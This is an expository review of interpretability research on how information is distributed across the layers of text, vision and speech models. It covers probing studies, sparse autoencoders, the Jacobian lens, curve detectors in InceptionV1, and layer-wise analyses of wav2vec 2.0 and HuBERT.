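Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the evidence in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* and concluded that it does not establish a pipeline-like separation of layers. Using a probe that also accounted for token position, training round and random seed, they found stronger regularities than those tied to depth. They still think BERT's structure has a linguistic basis, but they object to using layer depth as the main explanation of it.

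The original results seem best read that way too. Tasks can overlap a great deal even if they follow an order when averaged over thousands of sentences, and none of these statistics shows which layers BERT relies on. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information, the deletion hurt most at layers other than those expected if BERT worked as a pipeline.

### Words and their endings in newer models

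BERT is a small model by current standards. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) checked whether BERT's layer profiles carry over to newer models, using 25 models ranging from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They trained classifiers to recover two properties of a word in a sentence: its lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense or plural.

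A linear classifier identified a word's lemma most accurately near the input, with 80% to 100% accuracy in the first layers. Accuracy then fell in later layers, sometimes steeply. It dropped from about 90% to 30% in DeBERTa-v3-Large but fell much less in Pythia-6.9B. Accuracy declined in all six languages tested, but the size of the drop varied a lot. In Turkish it fell from 95% to 25%, and in Russian only to between 60% and 80%.

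A classifier with a hidden layer scored higher and lost less accuracy with depth, so some of this decline occurred because the deeper layers encoded information about the lemma in a form that a linear classifier couldn't decode. Hewitt and Liang's results on ELMo were consistent with this, since word identity was harder to decode from its upper layer.

For inflection, by contrast, linear accuracy stayed between 90% and 100% at nearly every layer, with Turkish a little lower. This flat profile is hard to reconcile with a strict pipeline, in which grammatical information should be most available at a particular stage, but it may have a simple explanation. When a tokenizer split a word into pieces, Li and Subramani used the vector of the last piece, which in English often contains the ending. If that piece is "-ed", a classifier can predict the past tense from the piece's identity alone, which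 the residual stream can carry to the top layer.

Whether accuracy on inflection stays flat across layers depends on the classifier. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, reached only 65% to 90%, and their accuracy declined with depth. The contrast between the two properties is more secure. It held across models that differ in size, architecture and training, and it persisted after instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

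### Fifty-eight properties of meaning

Tikhomirova and Wulff looked at a much wider range of properties than surface-level ones like lemmas and endings, using 58 measures that psychologists have collected for thousands of English words. Some record how common a word is or how quickly people recognise it. Others are ratings of how pleasant or concrete a word is, or how strongly it evokes a smell or a hand movement.

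They trained linear probes on five encoder models, which read a text in both directions as BERT does, and five decoder models, which predict the next token from the ones before it. The decoders included Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. For each property they computed a centre of mass across the layers. It resembles Tenney and colleagues' centre of gravity, but it weights each layer by how far its probe's selectivity exceeds that of the worst layer:

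$$\mathrm{COM} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} (\ell/L)\,\Delta R^2_{\mathrm{sel},\ell}}{\sum_{\ell} \Delta R^2_{\mathrm{sel},\ell}}$$

Word frequency and similar properties had earlier centres than emotional, sensory and social properties. Tikhomirova and Wulff measured how far the models agreed on the order of the 58 properties using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. When they averaged each word's vectors over many sentences, every pair of models scored above 0.30, and some pairs within the same architectural class scored above 0.70. The models still agreed without the frequency measures, which all had early centres and so might have produced the agreement on their own.

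They describe this ordering as remarkably consistent. That is fair for similar models but too strong for the most weakly correlated pairs, because a rank correlation of 0.30 allows considerable disagreement about which property comes before which. Many of the measures also overlap. Common words, for example, tend to be familiar and learned young, so the 58 profiles are far from independent tests.

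The apparent location of a property was much less stable than the order. A language model has no single vector for a word like "apple", since the vector depends on the text around it, and the researchers had to choose that text. They tried three options:

- the word on its own
- the word at the end of the question "What is the meaning of the word…?"
- the average of its vectors in 50 sentences taken from the web

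Both methods that supplied context made all 58 properties easier to decode. Context also flattened the profiles, which had sharper and later peaks for words on their own. With context, selectivity stayed at 80% to 90% of its maximum through large parts of the network, so the "best layer" may beat its neighbours by very little. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that the choice of text mattered about as much as the choice of model.

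Their version of selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. They shuffled the ratings among the words, trained the same probe on the shuffled ratings, and subtracted its $R^2$ from the $R^2$ on the real ones. ($R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.) The shuffled scores ran from −0.58 to −0.01, so subtracting them raised the result. If two layers both score 0.50 on the real ratings but −0.05 and −0.30 on the shuffled ones, their selectivities are 0.55 and 0.80. A layer can therefore have higher selectivity because its probe overfits noise more. This may partly explain why raw fit and selectivity were highest at such different layers in the encoder models.

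With either measure, though, less than 1% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the decoder.

### Why the last layer is rarely the best

People who want a vector that summarises a text for search or classification have usually taken it from the last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark, including classifying texts, grouping similar ones and reranking search results. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last, with an average advantage of 2% to 16%. The best layer was often around the middle.

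The effect appeared in more than one architecture. BERT and decoder transformers such as Pythia and Llama 3 showed it, and so did Mamba, a state-space model that carries information along the text in a running state instead of using attention.

Skean and colleagues explain it as compression. On their account, the middle layers discard low-level noise while keeping what matters, and the last layer becomes too specialised for the training objective. They measure compression with an entropy. For a prompt whose token vectors form the rows of a matrix $Z$, they compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^{T}$, which give the size of the activations along independent directions. With $p_i$ as each direction's share of the total,

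$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

Four directions with equal shares have an entropy of 1.39 (using natural logarithms). If one direction takes 97% and the other three take 1% each, the entropy falls to 0.17.

In Pythia, the entropy dips sharply in the middle layers. The dip deepened during training and was deeper in larger models, up to the 1 billion parameters tested. Skean and colleagues attribute it to next-token prediction, which they think pushes the network to filter out unneeded details. BERT's entropy stays high throughout, and Mamba's curve is flatter than Pythia's. In Pythia-410M, this entropy and several related measures tracked performance on the tasks across layers.

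But BERT and Mamba also do better on the tasks at an intermediate layer, and they have no deep dip in entropy, so the dip can't be the general reason middle layers do better. It might still add to the advantage in models like Pythia.

Low entropy also may not mean that the model has discarded information. In the example with shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the three small directions could carry as much information as before, while the other direction has simply grown very large. Li and Subramani found that in some models a single direction accounts for nearly all the variation in the middle layers, yet a linear classifier could still read inflection there almost perfectly. Belrose and colleagues' outlier dimensions in Pythia 12B are a likely source of such a pattern. A dip in entropy could therefore result from a few very large values or from the model discarding information, and we can't tell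 which from the entropy alone.

The other half of the explanation, that the last layer is specialised for its output, has broader support. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews work on how well each layer matches recordings of human brain activity. In one set of encoder–decoder text models, the match never peaked at the final layer. The review also describes multilingual models in which the correlation between representations of different languages grew until about three-quarters of the way through the network and then declined. The decline makes sense if the last layers have to choose words in a particular language.

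### Relations that peak twice

An informal report on an online forum contains a counterexample to the idea that abstraction rises to a single peak and then falls, which the evidence so far still allows. The report has not been peer reviewed, and its code was not public when it was posted, but the experiments are easy to follow.

The forum report describes classifiers trained on the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, a 28-layer model, at the final word of very short texts. Properties of one object, such as whether an apple is edible, were easiest to decode in layers 2 to 7. Decoding accuracy for relations between two objects peaked in layers 8 to 12. For analogies between two pairs, the classifier had to tell a valid analogy from one with its last two words swapped, and accuracy peaked in layers 10 to 15. These first results match what the depth account predicts.

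In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, the encoding of relations and analogies peaked around layers 12 to 16, dipped, and peaked again around layers 25 to 33. The pattern was clearest in the outputs of attention and the MLPs, before they join the residual stream. Qwen-2.5-72B showed the same pattern, but DeepSeek-V2.5, a larger model with a different design, did not.

The 3B model's peak for two-object relations lies between relative depths of about 0.26 and 0.41. The 70B model's second peak, between 0.30 and 0.41, matches it, but the 70B model's early peak, between 0.14 and 0.19, has no counterpart in the 3B model. The larger model therefore has an additional place where the relation is easy to decode. Comparing only the highest point of each curve could wrongly suggest that the relation had moved.

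The cause is unknown. The author also added about 100 words of filler after the objects and tried to decode the original relation from the last filler word. In the 70B model, this worked best around layer 35, near the second peak. The first peak may come from processing the phrase itself, and the second from combining it with the wider context. The evidence for this is weak because the author tested only 50 analogies on few models. The 70B model was also instruction-tuned, so size may not be the only relevant difference. The filler experiment shows that deep layers can hold quite specific information about two words from earlier in the text, which isn't abstraction in any ordinary sense.

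### Features that change depth

Researchers choose in advance which properties a probe tests for, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its features from the activations. Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer, which makes it hard to tell whether feature 50 at layer 3 is the same as feature 912 at layer 8. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one autoencoder on the residual stream vectors from every layer, so that a single dictionary of features covered the whole network.

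A feature was often active at only one layer for a given token, and that layer changed from token to token. This was surprising because the residual stream carries earlier additions forward, so a feature was expected to stay on once it switched on at some layer. A depth profile averaged over many tokens would show such a feature as spread across the network, even though it is active at only one layer for each token.

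Drifting directions could make one property look like several short-lived features. Lawson and colleagues tested for this by first translating the layers into a common format with pretrained tuned lenses, and the results were qualitatively similar. In larger models, features were more often active at several layers. The Toronto example from BERT may hint at the same thing, since the layer at which a property becomes available depends on how much context the word needs.

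### Words a layer is disposed to produce

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a newer method, the Jacobian lens, which identifies the words that an activation tends to make the model say, now or later in the text. It first estimates how the remaining layers transform the activation, then applies the same final output step as the logit lens.

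The method takes the residual stream vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ and considers how a tiny change to it would alter the last layer's vectors at that position and every later one. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes these effects. The researchers averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

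The lens averages across prompts to separate general tendencies from effects specific to one prompt. Suppose one direction raises the score of "spider" by 8 points in one prompt out of 1,000 and has no effect in the rest. Its average effect is 0.008 points. If a second direction raises the score by 1 point in every prompt, its average effect is 1 point, so the lens associates the second direction with "spider" much more strongly.

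At each layer, the researchers define the J-space as the set of activations they can build by adding up a small number of these word directions. They link it to global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account in which the brain makes a small part of its activity widely available for reasoning and speech. The comparison concerns function, and they take no position on whether the models have experiences. After discussions with Anthropic's team, Stanislas Dehaene, one of the theory's main proponents, and Lionel Naccache wrote a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They describe the finding as one about a band of intermediate layers.

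The band shows up when the lens is applied layer by layer to the same prompt. In roughly the first third of the model, the top words are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. Coherent words appear after that. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five while introspecting. The model output only the count, but the top words in the intermediate layers included words like "thoughts", as well as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. In the last few layers, the next number in the count replaced these words.

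Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space. The model still wrote fluently and parsed its input, but it performed poorly on more complex reasoning that it had to carry out internally. This indicates that the verbalizable directions play a causal role, which a list of top words couldn't show by itself.

The band's boundaries are less certain than its existence. The lens approximates all the remaining layers with a single averaged matrix, and near the input those layers make up most of the network. Noisy words in the first third could therefore mean either that the activations there aren't in a verbalizable format or that the approximation is poor. In its basic form, the lens also works only for concepts that correspond to a single token.

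At the other end of the network, part of the shift towards the next word follows from the mathematics. At the last layer, $J_\ell$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, because a change there affects only its own position and no layers remain to transform it. The rescaling step removes the multiple, so the lens returns the model's own prediction. This guarantees the result at the last layer, but it doesn't guarantee that the shift happens over a few layers rather than gradually across the network.

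### Which parts of the order hold up

In text models, the best-supported pattern is that basic properties of words appear early. Word identity is easiest to read from the early layers in all 25 of Li and Subramani's models, and word frequency appears in earlier layers than emotional and sensory meaning in Tikhomirova and Wulff's. The two teams tested different properties, with different probes and mostly different models. The pattern is fairly easy to explain, since the input vector encodes little more than a token's identity and the layers have to add everything else.

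The evidence for the change near the end is almost as strong. Embedding benchmarks, psycholinguistic probes and comparisons between languages all get worse results from the final layers than from earlier ones. The Jacobian lens returns the model's own output at the last layer by construction, but these methods don't. The effect is weaker in encoders when measured by raw fit, as we would expect if the training objective causes it.

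Much less is settled about the layers in between. Two models may both encode word frequency before pleasantness but differ in the depth of each, and changing the surrounding text can shift these depths by a similar amount. Grammar has no reliable stage of its own, since inflection is readable at almost every layer and the order of BERT's grammatical tasks holds on average but not for individual sentences. The readability of relations seems to peak at one depth in some models and at two in others.

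The idea that representations become more abstract with depth therefore describes only part of a text model. Representations become less tied to the current word as they move away from the input, but a decoder must finally predict a specific next token, and its last layers are among the least abstract in the network.

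## What image models encode at each depth

An image model starts from the colours of individual pixels, whereas a text model starts from tokens that already stand for words or parts of words. According to the usual account, an image model's early layers detect edges, later layers combine these into textures and simple shapes, and the last layers respond to objects. This account fits convolutional networks especially well, since each of their layers covers a wider area of the image than the one before.

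### From edges to dog heads

The most detailed evidence concerns InceptionV1, a convolutional network that Google trained to classify photographs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied its neurons one at a time, partly through feature visualization. This method starts with random noise, calculates how each pixel affects a chosen neuron, adjusts the pixels to make the neuron fire more strongly, and repeats the last two steps. The final picture is causal evidence of what activates the neuron, because its features appear there by raising the activation, but it doesn't show how the neuron affects the network's output. Olah and colleagues also collected the ImageNet photographs that activated each neuron most, to check whether it responded to anything else.

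Researchers found neurons for edges and curves in the early layers, and neurons for floppy ears and wheels in later ones. A companion article, summarised in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, describes eye detectors and crude detectors for very small heads within the first five layers. Detectors for some object parts therefore appear earlier than the usual account suggests.

One group of neurons, spread over four layers, responds to dog heads. Across three of these layers, separate pathways respond to left-facing and right-facing heads and inhibit each other. Later neurons combine the two pathways and are more abstract, in that they respond to a head facing either way.

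However, neurons don't always become easier to describe as their content becomes more abstract. In a fairly late layer, one neuron detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car information over several neurons that respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues regard this as superposition. Someone who inspected only that next layer would find polysemantic neurons and might miss the clean car detector one layer earlier.

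Many researchers doubt that such neurons detect what they seem to detect. A neuron that responds to fur texture and one that responds to dogs would fire for many of the same photographs. Curves make a better test case because researchers can draw them and vary one property at a time.

### How InceptionV1 detects a curve

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) reports curve neurons in four consecutive layers and focuses on ten in the third of these, 3b. Each of the ten responds most strongly to curves at a different orientation, and together they cover nearly the full range of orientations. They respond best to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels.

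The circuit begins with filters that detect edges at particular angles. Two layers later, some neurons respond to small concentric curves and others to a line with short lines sticking out of it. These neurons also fire weakly for a curve rotated by 180 degrees. The next layer, 3a, has more general curve detectors, but they still respond weakly to the opposite curve. In 3b, this unwanted response is gone.

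A 3b neuron takes a weighted sum over a 5 × 5 neighbourhood in 3a. If $a_c(x,y)$ is the activation of 3a neuron $c$ at position $(x, y)$, the 3b neuron computes approximately

$$a(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b + \sum_c \sum_{i,j} W_c[i,j]\, a_c(x+i,\, y+j)\Big).$$

Olah and colleagues found that the 3b neuron's weights from a 3a detector with the same orientation are strongly positive along an arc and close to zero or slightly negative elsewhere. Its weights from a detector with the opposite orientation are negative along the arc. The neuron therefore fires when short pieces of curve line up to form a longer one.

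As an invented example, suppose the arc passes through five of the 25 positions, the weights are +1 from the matching detector and −1 from the opposite one, and $b = -2$.

- A matching curve activates the matching detector at strength 1 in all five positions, so the neuron's output is $5 - 2 = 3$.
- A straight edge activates it at only 0.4, which gives $2 - 2 = 0$.
- An opposite curve activates the matching detector at 0.3 and the opposite detector at 1. The sum is $1.5 - 5 - 2 = -5.5$, which ReLU sets to zero.

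The negative weights in this example are enough to remove the weak response to the opposite curve. The layer after 3b uses the curve detectors to build detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes.

Cammarata labelled over 800 images by hand for one of the ten neurons, without seeing its activations. The labels separated cleanly by activation strength, and the strongest activations came from curves. But the neuron is rarely very active, and curves and imperfect curves together accounted for only 55% of its average activation. *Curve Detectors* attributes the rest to labelling errors and misfires, partly because closer inspection revealed subtle curves in many images he had labelled as having none.

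A more demanding test is to build the circuit from scratch. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand and found that its curve neurons approximated the real ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is unusually strong evidence that they understood the main mechanism. However, barely visible changes to a drawn curve could move the neurons' activation by several standard deviations, so the neurons aren't necessarily reliable curve detectors.

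All of this evidence comes from layers close to the pixels, where researchers can trace every connection back to the input. Fewer tests support the claims about dog heads and cars. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in other convolutional networks, including AlexNet and VGG19, but they say they have only anecdotal evidence that the same features form across models.

### What changes with attention

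In a vision transformer, attention can connect distant patches from the first layer, so the architecture doesn't force early layers to work locally. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) used CKA similarity to compare layers within and between several of these models and ResNets. The ResNets' layers fell into distinct stages, with low similarity between early and late layers. The transformers were much more uniform, and even their early and late layers had fairly similar representations. Roughly the lowest quarter of a transformer's layers resembled the lower half of a ResNet's, so the same relative depth did not correspond to the same stage of processing.

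The average distance between a patch and the patches an attention head draws on measures how far information travels. The lowest layers had both local and global heads, while the highest layers had only global ones. Larger transformers trained only on ImageNet, rather than a much larger dataset, did not develop local heads in their early layers and were less accurate. Local processing may therefore be useful in early layers even when the architecture doesn't impose it, although a shortage of data could also have harmed these models in other ways.

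The similarity between distant layers depends on the residual stream. Raghu and colleagues trained transformers that each lacked, in one block, the connections that add the block's input to its output. The layers before that block no longer resembled those after it, and removing the connections from a middle block also lowered performance by 4%. Later layers can still make important changes when similarity is high, because CKA gives most weight to the strongest directions. A large component carried forward unchanged can therefore hide smaller additions that matter for the answer.

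### Smooth and abrupt changes

A newer comparison measures which images a layer places close together. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, took each image's nearest neighbour in layer $A$ and checked how near it was in layer $B$. If there are $N$ images and $k_i$ is the rank in $B$ of the neighbour that was nearest to image $i$ in $A$ (1 if it is still the nearest), the information imbalance is twice the average rank divided by $N$:

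$$\mathrm{Imbalance}_{A \to B} \approx \frac{2}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} k_i$$

With 10,000 images, an average rank of 1,000 gives a score of 0.2, and unrelated layers score about 1. Unlike CKA, the score depends on which layer the neighbours are taken from. If layer $A$ arranges images by both shape and colour and layer $B$ by shape alone, neighbours in $A$ will usually be close in $B$, but neighbours in $B$ may have different colours and be far apart in $A$.

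Mahaut and Baroni compared three transformers with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Layers at similar relative depths were generally the most similar across models. iGPT, a transformer that predicts images pixel by pixel, was an exception because all its layers were much alike. Within the transformers, representations changed fairly smoothly from layer to layer. ConvNeXt's changed erratically, with an imbalance relative to its middle layer of about 0.2 at layer 5, 0.3 at layer 6 and below 0.2 at layer 7.

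Linear probes for individual ImageNet classes showed the same contrast. In an extreme case, the accuracy of a ConvNeXt probe jumped between 50% and 100% across layers. Some of this may be noise, because the probes were tested on a tenth of the validation images, or only about five per class if the validation set was the standard one. But the probes on iGPT and the vision transformer were tested on equally few images, and their accuracy changed more smoothly across layers.

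The experiments don't establish whether attention makes processing smooth and convolution makes it abrupt. In the paper's appendix, two ConvNeXt models with self-supervised objectives, which need no class labels, were markedly smoother than the classifier, though still less smooth than most of the transformers. Besides the objective, their training data or regularisation may also have contributed to the difference.

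### How the training objective moves the best layer

Mahaut and Baroni also tested which kinds of information shaped each layer. They selected 900 images with high, medium or low values for edge density, colour warmth or texture complexity, and counted how many of each image's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same one of these nine categories. In the early layers of all four models, more than 48% did, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. To test for meaning, they used a dataset in which several people had named the contents of each picture, and measured how many labels neighbouring images shared.

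| Model | Training objective | Low-level similarity with depth | Shared labels with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Class labels | Falls in late layers | Rises |
| ConvNeXt | Class labels | Falls in late layers | Rises |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervision and distillation | Stays high | Rises |
| iGPT | Next pixel | Peaks at 51% in the middle, then dips slightly | Low, with a peak in the middle |

Only the two classifiers lost their low-level organisation, probably because a classifier that has identified a dog can discard the colour of the grass around it, whereas iGPT needs local colours to predict the next pixel. This would also explain why iGPT's late layers group images less by meaning. In one example, the neighbours of a dog photograph were mostly other dogs in the late layers of the other three models, but in iGPT's late layers they had no clear connection in meaning.

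The change in neighbours doesn't establish that the classifiers discard low-level information, as Mahaut and Baroni say they do. Colour could become too small a part of the representation to affect which images are closest, yet still be easy for a probe to read. The test of meaning also used only 50 images. DINOv2 has wider layers than the ViT and nearly four times as many parameters, which may help it retain both kinds of information.

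Results from other models support the idea that the training objective affects which layers are most useful for classification. Alain and Bengio found that classes were easiest to decode from the last block of ResNet-50, which was trained on class labels. In *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) review work on models trained to colour black-and-white pictures, where the middle layers were better for classification. They report the same trend for iGPT and AIMv1, two autoregressive image models, which learn by predicting each part of an image from the parts before it, and for Toto, a video model. The pattern resembles what Skean and colleagues found in text decoders, whose last layers also seem specialised for generating output.

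These models differ in much more than their objectives, however. Raghu and colleagues came closer to a controlled experiment by training two versions of the same vision transformer on class labels. One predicted the class from a class token, and the other from the average of all the patch vectors. This difference changed what the late layers contained at each position. With a class token, individual patch vectors in the late layers predicted the image's class poorly, probably because they still described their own part of the picture. With averaging, a single patch vector in the last layer predicted the class about as well as all of them together.

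The best layer also depends on the property being detected. *Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports that classifiers trained to spot AI-generated images usually did best on CLIP layers before the last one. This makes sense if the evidence lies in fine visual detail that CLIP doesn't need to match pictures with captions.

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) studied how models encode which parts of an image belong to an object and which to its background. In most of the models, this distinction was easiest to decode at intermediate layers. Probes on early layers did better than chance on photographs but failed on artificial shapes, so they had probably learned cues that only tend to accompany objects in photographs. Testing on photographs alone would have made the distinction appear earlier in the network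 than it does.

### What sparse autoencoders add

SAEs offer a less constrained view of the hierarchy than probes, although people still have to interpret the features. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a supervised vision transformer. They annotated 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all. In the supervised model, features for colours and lines were common in the early layers, and features for objects became prominent later.

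Some features also resembled those in InceptionV1. Kim and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much earlier features influenced later ones. In one circuit, colour-contrast features fed into a line detector, which contributed to a simple curve detector and then to a more complex one at layer 3. The similarity is striking because InceptionV1 uses convolution and the other network uses attention, but their method bypasses the attention layers and doesn't explain how these layers move information.

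The same method traced how the model recognised a photograph of a Granny Smith apple. In layers 0 to 5, the three most important features at each layer mainly represented green. Features for round shapes appeared among the top three at layer 6, and features for round fruit by layer 8. A feature specific to Granny Smith apples appeared at layer 9 and remained important up to the output. This progression is close to a textbook hierarchy, though it is only one example.

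They tested the circuits more widely on 1,500 images by keeping only the selected features and setting the others to their median values. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the selected features preserved 94.1% of the supervised model's preference for the correct class, compared with 30.2% for randomly chosen features. For the class "freight car", one important feature was graffiti, an accidental clue in the training photographs.

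In blind ratings, the researchers and 16 non-experts generally found features in the early and late layers more interpretable than those in the middle. Kim and colleagues found that middle-layer features often represented things like vanishing points or the gap between two objects. Such features might be consistent but still hard to name. These ratings are also weaker evidence of interpretability than a test of whether people can predict a feature's response to new images.

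Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, replaced these judgements with a dictionary of categories. They trained an SAE on the class token at each of DINOv2's 40 layers and recorded which ImageNet classes activated each feature. WordNet, a database of word meanings, then supplied the narrowest category that contained all those classes. If $C_k$ is the set of classes that activate feature $k$ and $L(h_k)$ is the set of all ImageNet classes in that category,

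$$\mathrm{Coverage}(C_k) = \frac{|C_k|}{|L(h_k)|}.$$

A feature's coverage is the fraction of classes it fires for within the narrowest category that contains them all. A feature that fires for four of the five classes in a whale category has a coverage of 0.8. If it also fires for teapots, the narrowest shared category becomes so large that coverage falls almost to zero. At layer 24, most features fired either for one class or for many unrelated ones. Later layers had more features that matched whole categories. At layer 36, 90 features fired for every class in a category containing more than one class, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments.

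Across all layers, 479 of the 491,520 SAE features (about one in a thousand) had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the original coordinates. A feature can be useful without matching a WordNet category.

Olson and colleagues found little feature activity in DINOv2's early layers and concluded that the class token contained no information there. This doesn't show that the early layers as a whole lack information. Raghu and colleagues had already observed that the first half of a vision transformer carries the class token forward largely unchanged while updating the patch vectors much more, and that the second half does the reverse. A depth profile based on the class token partly reflects when the model gathers information into it, which may be long after the patches first represented that information.

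In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found a similar change in CLIP. They trained SAEs on every layer of its smaller image encoder, ViT-B/32, and counted the active features. For the class token, the number rose around layers 6 and 7. Patch vectors typically had 300 to 700 active features, while tokens in the language model GPT-2 averaged 20 to 50.

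If this gap reflects the models themselves, an image patch involves many more properties at once than a word does. That would make superposition harder to sustain and a patch harder to describe. But the number of active features also depends on the size of the SAE and how strongly its training penalises activity, so this comparison alone can't establish a difference between vision and language.

Joseph and colleagues also tested whether the features affected CLIP's output. They set a feature to a high value at every patch and measured how this changed the probabilities CLIP assigned to a list of words. At layer 11, 1,322 of the 12,000 features they examined passed their threshold for a specific effect, and about 100 could shift all the probability to one word. Many others had little effect or raised the probabilities of hundreds of unrelated words. So even near the output, a feature that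 responds to something recognisable may not have a clear effect on it.

### Written words in an image model

Goh and colleagues (2021) found that some late neurons in CLIP's image encoder responded both to an object and to its written name. A photograph of a spider and a picture of the word "spider" share almost no edges, textures or parts, so a neuron that fires for both can't be just a more elaborate shape detector. This finding doesn't fit the usual account, in which the highest level of an image model represents objects.

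CLIP's training on captions is a plausible explanation, since words visible in a photograph often help to predict its caption. According to Joseph and colleagues, Goh's team showed that writing a word such as "tiger" across a photograph can make CLIP classify it as a tiger. Joseph and colleagues reduced this error by suppressing SAE features for images that contained writing. Across their three tests of this kind, suppression worked best in the middle layers.

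These neurons are a problem for the view that the image encoder handles perception and the model attached after it handles language. In Venhoff and colleagues' adapter model, CLIP's layers make up the lower half of the combined stack, but an encoder of this kind can link an object with its name before any information reaches the language model.

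## Speech models: from sound to words in one stack

Speech offers the most direct test of whether a network handles perception before language. Text models start from tokens, image models can do much of their work without words, and the designers of adapter models put the language layers last. Models such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT take only sound as input and see no text during pretraining, but the sound contains phonemes, words and grammar. If words can first be decoded at a later layer than phonemes, that order must have come from learning to predict sound.

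### How wav2vec 2.0 learns

During training, Baevski and colleagues mask about 49% of the 20-millisecond frames from the convolutional layers before passing them to the transformer. They replace every masked frame with the same trained vector, and the transformer has to use the surrounding sound to work out what is missing. To choose which frames to mask, they pick 6.5% at random and mask a span of ten frames starting at each. The spans can overlap, so the masked stretches average 0.3 seconds.

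The transformer doesn't reconstruct the waveform. A separate module turns each frame's convolutional output into a target $q_t$ by choosing one of 320 entries from each of two codebooks, which the model learns during the same training run. The transformer's output $c_t$ then has to match $q_t$ better than it matches 100 distractors, which are the targets of other masked frames in the same recording. With $Q_t$ for the set of all 101 candidates, the loss is

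$$\mathcal{L}_m = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde{q} \in Q_t} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde{q})/\kappa)},$$

where sim is cosine similarity and $\kappa = 0.1$. If the similarity is 0.8 for the true target and 0.3 for every distractor, the true target gets a probability of $2981/(2981 + 2009) = 0.60$ and the loss is 0.52. A second term in the loss encourages the model to use all the codebook entries.

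Each target describes about 25 milliseconds of sound. The objective does not include phonemes or words, so training favors representing them only if they help predict the hidden sound.

### HuBERT's two training rounds

*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) keeps the architecture and the masking but changes the targets. It sorts the frames into clusters before training, and the model learns to predict the cluster of each masked frame. The loss has almost the same form as the one above, but the candidates are all the clusters instead of a sample from the recording.

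In the first round, Hsu and colleagues sorted MFCCs, a standard summary of the sound in a short stretch of audio, into 100 clusters and trained a network for 250,000 steps with those clusters as targets. They then ran speech through this network, sorted its layer 6 activations into 500 clusters, and used those as the targets for the second round, in which they trained a new network for 400,000 steps.

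To find out how closely the clusters match phonemes, they measured the share of the uncertainty about the phoneme $y$ that disappears once the cluster $z$ is known:

$$\mathrm{PNMI} = 1 - \frac{H(y \mid z)}{H(y)}$$

If knowing the cluster reduces uncertainty about the phoneme from 5 bits to 2, the score is 0.6. The first-round targets scored about 0.25 and the second-round targets about 0.69. The larger number of clusters explains little of this increase, since 500 MFCC clusters scored only 0.29. The second network therefore learns to predict targets that are much closer to phonemes, without using any phoneme labels.

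Hsu and colleagues also clustered the activations of every layer. In the first-round network, the clusters matched phonemes best around layer 6 and much worse in the last few layers. In the second-round network, the match generally improved with depth. They suspected that the last layers of the first network had learned to reproduce its poor training targets.

### The order in wav2vec 2.0 and its reversal

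Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, found a sequence across the layers of wav2vec 2.0, from acoustic detail through phonemes and word identity to word meaning. They mostly measured this without training classifiers. They used canonical correlation to compare each layer with spectrogram features for acoustic detail, and with GloVe vectors, which represent words by the contexts in which they appear, for word meaning. For phonemes and word identity, they clustered the activations and measured how much information the clusters gave about the labels.

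In the 12-layer model, the phoneme score peaked around layers 6 and 7 and the meaning score at layers 7 and 8, so the stages overlap heavily. They are easier to separate in a 24-layer model trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks, where the word identity score was highest across layers 12 to 18 and the meaning score across layers 14 to 16.

The sequence then reverses in the later layers, which become more similar to the convolutional output again, while their scores for words and meaning fall. This makes sense because the training targets come from that output.

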